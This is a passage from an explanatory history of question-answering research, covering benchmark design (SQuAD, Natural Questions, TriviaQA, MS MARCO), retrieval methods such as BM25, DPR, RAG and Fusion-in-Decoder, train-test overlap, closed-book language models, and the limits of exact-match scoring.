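| It was a simple one-step question | 8 |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer in the dataset | 4 |

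HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively. The one-paragraph reader scored close to chance on those that clearly needed both dates, so part of the dataset did test multi-hop reasoning as intended.

One possible fix was to use better decoys. Choosing the eight decoy paragraphs that looked most convincing to the one-paragraph reader cut its F1 to 46.8, but retraining it on such decoys raised the score to 60.1. The reader did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia, with an F1 of 38.4, mostly because the search often missed one of the relevant paragraphs. *Quizbowl* (2019), which describes a trivia format for students, notes that trivia players had also tried to write questions with several steps, and that it is hard to make the steps necessary.

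### Questions that beat a system

Other dataset makers used an existing system while writing their questions. DROP, a 2019 dataset about numbers and quantities, left out questions that a reading model of the time could already answer. Some trivia writers wrote questions meant to fool a program. In one, the narrator of a story called *Cogwheels* opens *Crime and Punishment* and finds that it has become *The Brothers Karamazov*. The correct answer was the author of *Cogwheels*, but the program confidently answered Dostoyevsky.

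This kind of filtering guarantees that the system used to filter the questions will score low, at least at first. The low score is much weaker evidence of how the next system will perform or how often users will ask such questions. Sugawara and colleagues warned against simply keeping the hard half of a dataset, because removing one bias this way can create another.

### Had the field overfitted SQuAD?

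After several years of submissions, there was reason to distrust even the hidden SQuAD test. Every team could see which designs had scored well and build on them. A design can score well partly by luck on particular questions, so repeatedly building on the top scorers could favor designs that happened to suit the test, until the ranking no longer reflected how well systems answered new questions.

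Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested this by repeating SQuAD's data collection. They took 2016 versions of 48 unused articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages and gave crowd workers the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay. They then used the new questions to test more than 100 of the systems submitted to Stanford, and repeated the process with text from *The New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

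For a human comparison, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500.

| Source of the new questions | Systems' average loss in F1 | People's loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On new Wikipedia questions, the systems kept nearly the same scores and ranking. Human scores fell slightly more than the systems' scores, so the new questions were probably a little harder or noisier. There was no sign that years of competition had made the test less reliable. This is strong evidence that SQuAD's ranking was a sound measure of one skill, marking answers to crowd workers' questions in Wikipedia paragraphs.

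Models' scores dropped more than people's when the questions were about text unlike SQuAD's. BERT's F1 was 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on Amazon reviews, and BiDAF's fell from 77.2 to 56.2. Differences in answer type, grammar and the kinds of reasoning required did not explain the losses. Systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on the other test sets, and each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on the Amazon questions. The field's progress by 2020, seven years after MCTest, was therefore not limited to a single benchmark.

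The researchers answered SQuAD questions themselves and scored an F1 of 95.1, about four points above the crowd workers' official 91.2. XLNet, a 2019 network and the best system they tested, also scored 95.1. Machines matched practised readers on SQuAD more than a year after the headlines of January 2018, and they were still well behind them on Amazon reviews.

### What a reading test should test

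By 2019 some researchers were tired of new question-answering datasets. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, thought the complaint was misplaced because question answering is a format, like multiple choice. A question can ask for a sum, a route to the hospital or the killer of a president, and these tasks have little in common except that they are phrased as questions. "Yet another" dataset in that format may therefore test something quite new.

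"Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?" (2019) proposes replacing every question in a dataset with a code number to check whether the task requires understanding questions. If the task stays the same, as it would for a thousand versions of "When was this person born?", the system only has to fill slots in a table. If the task can no longer be done, the wording of the questions matters. The question format is useful mainly when people want the answers, or when a researcher wants to probe how well a system understands a text that no fixed notation could capture. Reading comprehension belongs to the second use.

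Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, complained that dataset makers had settled for difficult questions without working out which ones to ask. They compared this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises in the gym look hard. David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project, co-wrote the paper.

"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" (2020) proposed that test makers first decide what a reader should know after finishing a text. For stories, it listed where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. In a short story where a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks and runs back inside, a reader should know that Rover was in the yard when he barked, that it is still raining at the end, and that he went in because he would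 rather be dry. Few question writers would ask about any of this because the answers are too obvious to people, so a test made only of interesting questions never checks them.

Dunietz and colleagues wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two RACE stories, usually asking for each fact in two different ways. XLNet got 81.75 percent on RACE but only 37 percent on the new questions. Guessing would get 15 percent, and two of the researchers' colleagues averaged 96. XLNet got both versions of a question right only 20 percent of the time.

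The experiment is small, and its misleading wrong options used words from near the relevant part of the story. Some of XLNet's failure may therefore reflect the weakness that Jia and Liang had already found, rather than an inability to track where Rover was. But the gap between 82 and 37 percent on the same kind of story is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a high RACE score was weak evidence that a model could answer questions about a story's plain facts.

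Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, questioned whether the rankings could identify the better system. They argued that a benchmark with a ranking is a trivia tournament, and that trivia organisers have decades of practice at running those. Questions that every contestant gets right, or every contestant gets wrong, do not help rank them. In one of their simulations, 2,500 questions were enough to tell two systems apart if every question was useful, but 15,000 were needed if three quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked.

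Trivia writers also remove ambiguity from their questions before a contest, but real searches can be ambiguous. Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, includes a question about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics and gives 1960 and 1980 as the answers. Those are the men's wins, and the women's team won in 1998 and 2018. A system gets credit for making the same assumption as the annotator, that the question is about the men's team.

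The two groups disagree about difficulty, but they also want different things from a test. An obvious question that every system answers correctly doesn't help rank them. But obvious questions may matter most for finding out whether a system is safe to use on patients' histories, and a test maker with that purpose cannot leave them out just because current systems answer them correctly.

XLNet-123, a variant of XLNet, led the original by almost four points on SQuAD's development questions. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger read the answers to a sample of 100 questions that XLNet-123 had won and found that about two thirds of the wins were spurious, mostly because the two models' answers were equally good. Miller and colleagues' figures also give reason to doubt the lead, since XLNet-123 scored slightly lower than the original on the hidden test, with 94.9 against 95.1.

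Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suggested going back to annual contests like TREC's, in which all the systems would answer a new, smaller set of questions at the same time. The systems' builders could then see the questions and challenge unfair marking before the scores became final.

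## Searching and reading combined, 2017–2020

Systems on the SQuAD ranking did not have to search, because every question came with the paragraph that answered it. TREC systems had searched a million news articles, but most picked out answers with hand-made types and rules. In 2017 Chen and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook combined the two lines of work in DrQA, which searched all of English Wikipedia and then read what it found with a neural network. Saha Roy credits this combination with reviving question answering over text at a time when systems answered many factoid questions from knowledge bases instead.

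### DrQA

Watson drew on encyclopedias, news articles and databases, so it often met the same fact several times. DrQA had only Wikipedia, where a fact may appear once. It handled a question such as "How many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933?" in four steps:

1. **Search.** The program compared the question with each of 5,075,182 articles by their shared words and shared pairs of neighbouring words. A match counted for more if the word was frequent in the article and rare elsewhere. The five best articles went on to the reader.
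2. **Mark the words.** Each word of each paragraph got its word vector, a flag for whether the question contained the same word, and a second vector that mostly reflected the question words closest to it in meaning.
3. **Find the ends.** A recurrent network gave every word a score as the start of the answer and another as the end, much as BiDAF did.
4. **Choose across paragraphs.** The program compared the raw scores of spans from all the paragraphs and returned the highest. Probabilities would not have worked here, because they add up to 1 within each paragraph, so an irrelevant paragraph could still have a confident favourite.

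DrQA's reader depended heavily on matching the question's words. Its F1 on SQuAD fell from 78.8 to 77.3 without the flags marking passage words that also appeared in the question, and by the same amount without the vector that matched each passage word to similar question words. Removing both lowered it to 59.4. "Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler," which introduced FastQA, reported a similar dependence in 2017.

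Chen and colleagues then took away the paragraphs and asked DrQA the SQuAD development questions on their own:

| What the reader received | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The right paragraph | 69.5 |
| The right article | 49.4 |
| Five articles from a search of Wikipedia | 27.1 |

Most failures happened in the reading rather than the search. For 77.8 percent of the questions, at least one of the five retrieved articles contained the text of the answer, compared with 62.7 percent for Wikipedia's own search engine. Even inside the right article, the reading model often chose a sentence on the same subject that did not answer the question. Some questions also made no sense on their own, such as one about the body of water to the east that did not mention Southern California.

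The team also tried old TREC questions, the Freebase questions of WebQuestions, and WikiMovies, a set of questions about films. These came with answers but no paragraphs, so the team made training examples automatically. For each question, a program kept paragraphs from the retrieved articles that contained the known answer and shared words with the question. Training on examples guessed this way is called distant supervision.

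| Questions | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| TREC, 1999–2002 | 19.7 | 25.4 |
| WebQuestions | 11.8 | 20.7 |
| WikiMovies | 24.5 | 36.5 |

The TREC figure is well below the 83 percent that the best system of 2002 scored on that year's questions. The comparison is unfair to DrQA because the 2002 system could exploit repetition in a million news articles, and human assessors marked its answers, while a program checked DrQA's against a list. Still, a neural reader near the top of the SQuAD ranking could not yet replace the older pipelines.

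### Questions from trivia players

Chen and colleagues suspected that combining searching and reading might require questions written for the purpose. Trivia websites were one source of questions. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league sites. Only then did they look for evidence, by sending each question to Bing and fetching the Wikipedia pages of the people and things it named.

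The people who wrote TriviaQA's questions knew the answers but weren't working from a particular paragraph, so the questions match the wording of the evidence less closely than SQuAD's do. In a sample of 100 questions with Wikipedia evidence, 40 needed more than one sentence to answer, over three times the share in SQuAD. BiDAF scored 68 percent on SQuAD but 40 percent on TriviaQA.

Trivia writers also pack in clues to entertain the players. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. A program can find Brigham Young from the last clue alone. Hardly anyone who wanted to know the answer would ask the question that way.

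Joshi and colleagues kept any document that contained the answer's text, even if it didn't support the answer. For example, one question asks which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, and an article that opens by calling *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film contains the answer without mentioning the campaign. Joshi and colleagues put human accuracy at 79.7 percent, but they tested one person, who answered only when the document held enough facts, so the figure also depends on how often the documents did.

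### Questions from search users

Microsoft built MS MARCO from questions in Bing's logs, asked by people who did not know the answer. The dataset began with about 100,000 questions and grew to 1,010,916, according to a later version of *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). Each question came with about ten passages that Bing had retrieved. Paid editors wrote an answer from those passages or marked the question as unanswerable.

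The questions were messier than SQuAD's. One example was "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada" (OSAP is Ontario's student aid scheme). Software classified 53 percent of them as asking for a description and only 6 percent as asking for a person, whereas names, places and dates had dominated TREC's first test.

Answers written in free text were again hard to grade. According to *S-Net* (2017), the official scorer used BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely the sequence of words in an answer matches a reference answer. An answer that states the same fact in different words can score badly on both.

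MS MARCO also became a test of search. In 2018 Microsoft released all 8.8 million passages as one collection, with a record of which passages the editors had used to write their answers. The editors did not have to mark every useful passage, so the record is incomplete, as it was in TREC's collections.

### Natural Questions

Google's Natural Questions also came from search logs, but its makers kept answers that a program could check. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, started from queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period. Simple rules picked out those that looked like questions. They kept a question if a Wikipedia page was among Google's top five results, and gave the question and the page to one of about 50 annotators, who spent 80 seconds on average on three decisions:

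1. **Is it a good question?** The annotator judged this before seeing the page, and rejected questions that were ambiguous, asked for opinions or rested on a clear false belief. This removed 14 percent.
2. **Is there a long answer?** This is the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page with everything a reader needs to work out the answer. For 37 percent of the questions the page had none, and the annotator marked "null".
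3. **Is there a short answer?** This is one or more names or phrases inside the long answer, or "yes" or "no". Another 13 percent had only a long answer, such as the question of why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R".

A short answer was therefore available for only 36 percent of the questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the rest because they considered deciding whether to answer a core part of the task. SQuAD 2.0 also had unanswerable questions, but crowd workers had written those to be unanswerable, whereas in Natural Questions the page lacked the information.

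Four experts checked a sample of 139 answers. They accepted 90 percent of the long answers and 84 percent of the short ones, though they judged about a third of all the answers correct but debatable. In one debatable case, the question was who first saw Earth from space, and the answer came from a page that described Yuri Gagarin as the first person in outer space. That probably answers the question, assuming he could see Earth from his capsule.

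Annotators also marked different words as the answer to the same question. Asked where blood goes after leaving the right ventricle, 25 annotators gave 11 distinct correct short answers, from "lungs" to a long phrase about the pulmonary arteries. To allow for this, five people annotated every development and test question. If at least two of them gave an answer, the system had to match one of the five annotations; otherwise it had to return null.

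The human score was better founded than SQuAD's. The team collected 25 annotations for each question in a sample. They set five aside as references and combined the other 20 into a "super-annotator", which returned the most common answer if at least eight people had given one, and null otherwise.

| F1 | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained baseline, test questions | 55.0 | 35.1 |
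| One annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Super-annotator | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues treated the last row as the upper bound. They pointed out that a system could beat a single annotator without reading better than a person, because it could learn how often annotators disagree and give the answer most of them would choose. Anyone claiming that a system had beaten "humans" would need to say which row it had passed.

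Researchers who wanted to test search soon dropped most of this design. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made an "open" version by removing the Wikipedia page and keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five words or word-like units. This left about 29 percent of the training questions and 3,610 test questions. Every question in this version has an answer, so a system again loses nothing by guessing. Most Natural Questions scores in open-domain research come from this version.

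### TREC's questions again

CuratedTREC, which Petr Baudiš and Jan Šedivý assembled in 2015, consists of 2,180 questions from the TREC tracks of 1999 to 2002. Lee and colleagues group it with Natural Questions as a dataset whose question writers did not know the answers. That is true of the questions taken from search logs, but not of most of the 1999 questions, which make up at most a tenth of the set.

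### BM25

Most of these systems needed a search step, and the method to beat was BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues used at TREC in the mid-1990s. It is a refined way of counting shared words. A passage scores points for each question word it contains:

score = Σ idf(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

The sum runs over the words t of the question. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length. The weight of a word depends on its rarity:

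idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, tuned them to 0.9 and 0.4.

Suppose "Mahal" occurs in 100 of a million passages and "the" in 900,000. Then "Mahal" has a weight of 9.2 and "the" a weight of 0.1. In a passage of average length, a word's weight is multiplied by 1 if the word occurs once, by 1.31 if it occurs twice, and by 1.74 if it occurs ten times. The multiplier never exceeds 1.9. Ten uses of "the" therefore add about 0.18 to the passage's score, while one use of "Mahal" adds 9.2. In a passage of twice the average length, the multiplier for one occurrence is 0.84 instead of 1, because a long passage is more likely to contain a word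 by chance.

Like every method that counts words, BM25 fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One useful passage says that Sala Baker is best known for playing "the villain Sauron", but BM25 does not match "villain" to "bad guy".

### Learning to search

The alternative, dense retrieval, turns the question and each passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a question's vector is close to those of the passages that answer it. Separate networks, called the question encoder and the passage encoder, produce the two kinds of vector. Each passage's score is the inner product of its vector and the question's, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

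The networks process the question and the passage separately, which loses some detail. But a program can compute the passage vectors once, store them, and quickly compare each new question with millions of them.

Training is harder, because word vectors and language models do not arrange passages this way without further training. When Lee and colleagues searched with ready-made vectors from two language models, their system answered fewer than 5 percent of the Natural Questions test correctly. They pretrained their own system, ORQA, on a task they invented, called the inverse cloze task. A program removed a sentence from its passage, rather than a word from a sentence, and the network had to pick the right passage from a batch of 4,096.

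In one such sentence, "they" are slower than horses but can outrun predators. The right passage is about zebras, but the word "zebra" doesn't appear in the sentence, so the network has to learn more than word matching. The program left the sentence in its passage in a tenth of the cases, because matching words is still useful. Always removing it lowered the final system's score by almost 10 points, and never removing it lowered the score by 6.

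After the warm-up, ORQA needed only questions and answers. It searched 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text, and training raised the scores of the blocks and spans that contained the right answer. The table compares it with a system that had the same kind of BERT reader but searched with BM25:

| Questions | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the text | BM25 | ORQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
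| WebQuestions | No | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTREC | Mostly no | Mostly no | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | No | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Keyword search beat learned search when the question writer already knew the answer, and lost to it otherwise. Lee and colleagues explain that people who know the answer put hints into the question, and that SQuAD's writers also borrowed the paragraph's words. Swanson had criticized the first Cranfield experiment for the same problem some sixty years earlier.

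There are only five datasets, and they differ in other ways. SQuAD's questions all come from 536 articles, so a network that learns to search from the training questions learns about different articles from those it is tested on. The ORQA team advised others to stop using SQuAD for this purpose. ORQA's vectors also had only 128 numbers, which made it hard to distinguish exact names. When asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, ORQA gave a date from a passage about the series' first book.

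### Dense Passage Retrieval

Karpukhin and colleagues at Facebook showed that the warm-up training was unnecessary given enough questions paired with passages that answered them. Their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) used two copies of BERT, one for questions and one for passages, to turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers. It searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each.

A network that learns to search needs wrong passages as well as right ones. DPR got most of them for nothing by training on several questions at once and treating each question's right passage as a wrong answer to all the others. Suppose that a batch has two questions, with the vectors (1, 0) for the one about the bad guy and (0, 1) for the one about the Taj Mahal. The passage about Sauron has the vector (2, 1) and the passage about Agra has (1, 3). The inner products are:

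| | Sauron passage | Agra passage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings? | 2 | 1 |
| Where is the Taj Mahal? | 1 | 3 |

The network turns each row into probabilities. The Sauron passage gets e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 for its question, and the Agra passage gets e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88. The loss for each question is minus the logarithm of the right passage's probability, or 0.31 for the first question and 0.13 for the second. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce these losses, which moves each question closer to its own passage and further from the other.

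The Agra passage is easy to rule out for a question about Sauron. DPR therefore added a harder wrong passage for each question, one that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Suppose the added passage for the first question describes where the films were shot and has the vector (2, 0). It scores 2, the same as the right passage. The right passage's probability is now only 0.42 and the loss is 0.86, so the network has more to learn.

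Both tricks helped. The usual measure is the share of questions for which the top 20 passages include the answer's text. On Natural Questions development data this was 63.1 percent with seven wrong passages from outside the batch, 69.1 percent with seven from inside it, 73.0 percent with 127, and 78.0 percent with the hard passages added. The test results were:

| Questions | Answer in top 20, BM25 | Answer in top 20, DPR | Exact match, BM25 | Exact match, DPR |
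|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

DPR still lost to BM25 on SQuAD, but it won on TriviaQA, where ORQA had narrowly lost. Keyword search therefore does not seem to gain an advantage just because question writers know the answer, though it may when they have just read the passage.

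Better search also did not guarantee better answers. On CuratedTREC, DPR found the answer for an additional 9 percent of the questions, but the final score rose by only one point, probably because the dataset had too few questions for training the reader. Starting from a reader trained on Natural Questions and training the search on several datasets raised the score to 49.4.

DPR beat BM25 on Natural Questions with only 1,000 training examples, but it took much longer to set up. Computing the passage vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and building the index took another 8.5 hours, while a BM25 index took about 30 minutes.

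### Writing the answer instead of copying it

Reading models from DrQA to DPR answered questions by copying a span of text from a single passage. In 2020, two Facebook teams replaced this kind of model with one that generates the answer word by word.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined DPR with BART, a network with 400 million parameters that had learned to restore damaged text. Their retrieval-augmented generation model, or RAG, finds a handful of passages, writes from each one separately, and then combines the results:

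P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the search gives one passage a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the answer generator would produce "Agra" with probability 0.7 from the first and 0.5 from the second. The total probability of "Agra" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. A variant computes this sum for each word, so one answer can draw on several passages. Training adjusts the question encoder and the answer generator together, without labels showing which passage is right.

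A model that generates its answers can use a passage that hints at the answer without stating it. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which none of its retrieved passages contained the answer, while a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers must have come from what BART learned in training. RAG also kept facts in a separate index, so the team could update them by swapping the index.

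*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, which pairs the question with each of 100 retrieved passages and encodes each pair separately. The decoder then attends to all 100 encoded pairs together as it writes the answer. Because the passages do not attend to each other during encoding, the computation needed to encode them grows in proportion to their number rather than its square.

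| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with a BERT reader (2019) | 26.5 | 47.1 |
| ORQA (2019) | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| DPR (2020) | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (2020) | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (2020) | 51.4 | 67.6 |

RAG had only a small advantage over DPR, and none on TriviaQA. Fusion-in-Decoder was clearly better. Its score rose by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA when it read 100 passages instead of 10, while most readers that copy answers from the text had stopped improving at 10 to 20.

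The gain probably came more from combining passages than from generating the answer. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) later let an encoder share information between passages, without a separate network to generate the answer. It beat the previous best score on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of the parameters.

Searching for text also worked better at this stage than relying on what a model had memorized. T5, a network with 11 billion parameters that answered without consulting any text, scored 36.6 on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 44.1 with 770 million parameters and an ordinary BM25 search. Izacard and Grave estimate that the two systems needed about the same storage.

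### Questions with answers in the training data

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined how much of this progress depended on overlap between training and test questions. The datasets' creators had split them at random into training and test sets. No question appeared word for word in both, but near-copies did. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" closely matches the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall".

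The three researchers manually compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. They also used a program to count how many test answers appeared among the training answers.

| Share of test questions with | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| their answer in the training set | 57.9% | 63.6% | 71.7% |
| a near-copy in the training set | 27.5% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

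In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from the training version by only a word or two. They then rescored existing systems on each part of the test. These are the exact match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question seen | Only answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
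| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5, without searching | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, without searching | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is a baseline that finds the training question closest to the new one and repeats its answer. It cannot give an answer that is absent from the training data, yet it slightly beat BART. Natural Questions had already reported a milder version of this result, in which copying the annotation of the closest training question gave an F1 of 31.4 on the test set's long answers.

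Only part of the fall from left to right is due to memorising. Answers that recur across a dataset tend to be common ones, such as countries and famous people, which may be easier to find anyway. The five trained systems are in the same order in the first and last columns, so the benchmark had ranked them correctly, but its overall scores did not show how far apart they were. T5 was less than 5 points behind DPR on the whole test but scored half as much as DPR on questions with new answers.

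A search company might reasonably want repeated questions in its test, since its users ask the same things in slightly different words every day. But on questions that tested whether a system could find and read a new fact, the best score in 2020 was closer to one third than to one half.

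## Question answering with large language models, 2020–2026

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how many facts Google's language model T5 kept from its training by having it answer questions from the Natural Questions benchmark without searching. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, they compared the test to a closed-book exam.

### Answers from memory

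T5 learned language by restoring stretches of words that a program had cut out of web pages. Roberts and colleagues then trained it on questions and answers alone, ignoring the documents that came with them. They tried four sizes of the network. The scores are exact match:

| Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
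| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra practice | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

T5 received extra training on cloze questions, in which it restored names and dates that a program had hidden in Wikipedia sentences. This training helped most on TriviaQA, adding 10 points. Increasing the number of parameters fiftyfold added 21 points on TriviaQA but only 7 on Natural Questions.

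Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that a closed-book model gives no source, makes up realistic-looking answers when it is unsure, and offers no simple way to correct or update a fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) tested BART, a smaller network, with SQuAD and found that it struggled both to remember details and to answer questions about what it did remember.

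GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), could answer questions without training on question-answer pairs. It scored 64.3 percent on TriviaQA with no examples in its prompt, 68.0 percent with one, and 71.2 percent with several. Fusion-in-Decoder, which used both search and training on question-answer pairs, scored 67.6 percent.

### How much space an answer needs

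The EfficientQA contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020, compared model parameters and stored text, such as a copy of Wikipedia, by the disk space they took up. Teams submitted complete systems, and the organisers measured the total size of the code, parameters and any stored text. One track had no size limit, two had limits of 6 gibibytes (GiB) and 500 mebibytes (MiB), and in the fourth the smallest system that could answer 25 percent of the questions won. The test used new, hidden questions in the style of Natural Questions.

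Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, report 39 submissions from 18 teams. These are some of the top results, first by exact match and then as judged by people:

| Track | System | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Microsoft | 54.0 | 65.8 | 78.1 |
| No limit | Facebook | 53.9 | 67.4 | 79.9 |
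| 6 GiB | Facebook | 53.3 | 65.2 | 76.1 |
| 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook | 33.4 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| 500 MiB | Naver | 32.1 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| Smallest | University College London and Facebook | 26.8 | 32.5 | 41.2 |

Systems that retrieved answers from stored text did better than those that relied on model parameters alone. Facebook's 6 GiB entry dropped more than a quarter of its passages and compressed the rest, yet scored less than a point below the systems with no size limit. A closed-book T5 of nearly the same size, 5.65 gigabytes, answered 28 percent of questions correctly.

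Instead of passages, the London entry stored 2.3 million questions and answers that a program had written from Wikipedia. The system returned the answer to the stored question closest to the new one. FAQ Finder had used this method in the 1990s, but its list was not written by a program. A 29-megabyte version with 40,000 generated pairs came within about a point of the 5.65-gigabyte T5.

The organisers also invited trivia enthusiasts to play against their baseline systems. Only two of the five human teams came out ahead.

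### Why string matching stopped working

Exact-match scoring had always rejected some correct answers. For EfficientQA, three people rated each answer, and most systems' scores rose by about a fifth to a quarter over their automatic scores. The human ratings also reversed the order of the top two systems in both the unlimited and the 500 MiB tracks.

Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous questions. "Who has the most superbowl rings" could mean a player, a team or anyone including coaches, and the raters could not agree on which readings to allow. When Min and colleagues kept only unambiguous questions, the ranking stayed the same except that Microsoft's system and Facebook's 6 GiB system changed places, though they write that it did not change.

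Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that only 62 percent were wrong. For example, T5 had named the actress who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black* as "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", while the answer key listed "kate mulgrew". After allowing for such cases and for unanswerable questions, they estimated T5's true score on Natural Questions at 57.8.

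String comparison became much less reliable for scoring answers once models began answering in whole sentences. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives an example in which the key is "8 September 2010" and the answer states that the game *Amnesia* "was released on September 8, 2010". A string comparison marks this answer wrong, although the dates are the same.

For *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 test questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia. The other two were InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, tested closed-book with and without 64 example questions in its prompt. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced them, using a search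 engine where necessary, and a third settled the 202 disagreements.

| System | Exact match | Rank of 12 | Judged by people | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 1 | 73.1 | 2 (tied) |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 2 | 71.4 | 4 (tied) |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 47.8 | 8 | 64.8 | 11 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 10 | 58.8 | 12 |
| InstructGPT with examples | 33.9 | 11 | 75.8 | 1 |
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6 | 12 | 71.4 | 4 (tied) |

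The two systems ranked lowest by exact match came first and joint fourth in the human ranking. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.23. InstructGPT's first place in the human ranking is less certain, since its lead of 2.7 points on 301 questions is about eight answers.

Half of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected reworded the answer in the key. Another fifth answered questions with many possible answers, and 15 percent were either more or less precise than the key, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". In the rest, the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong, as when one key named K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

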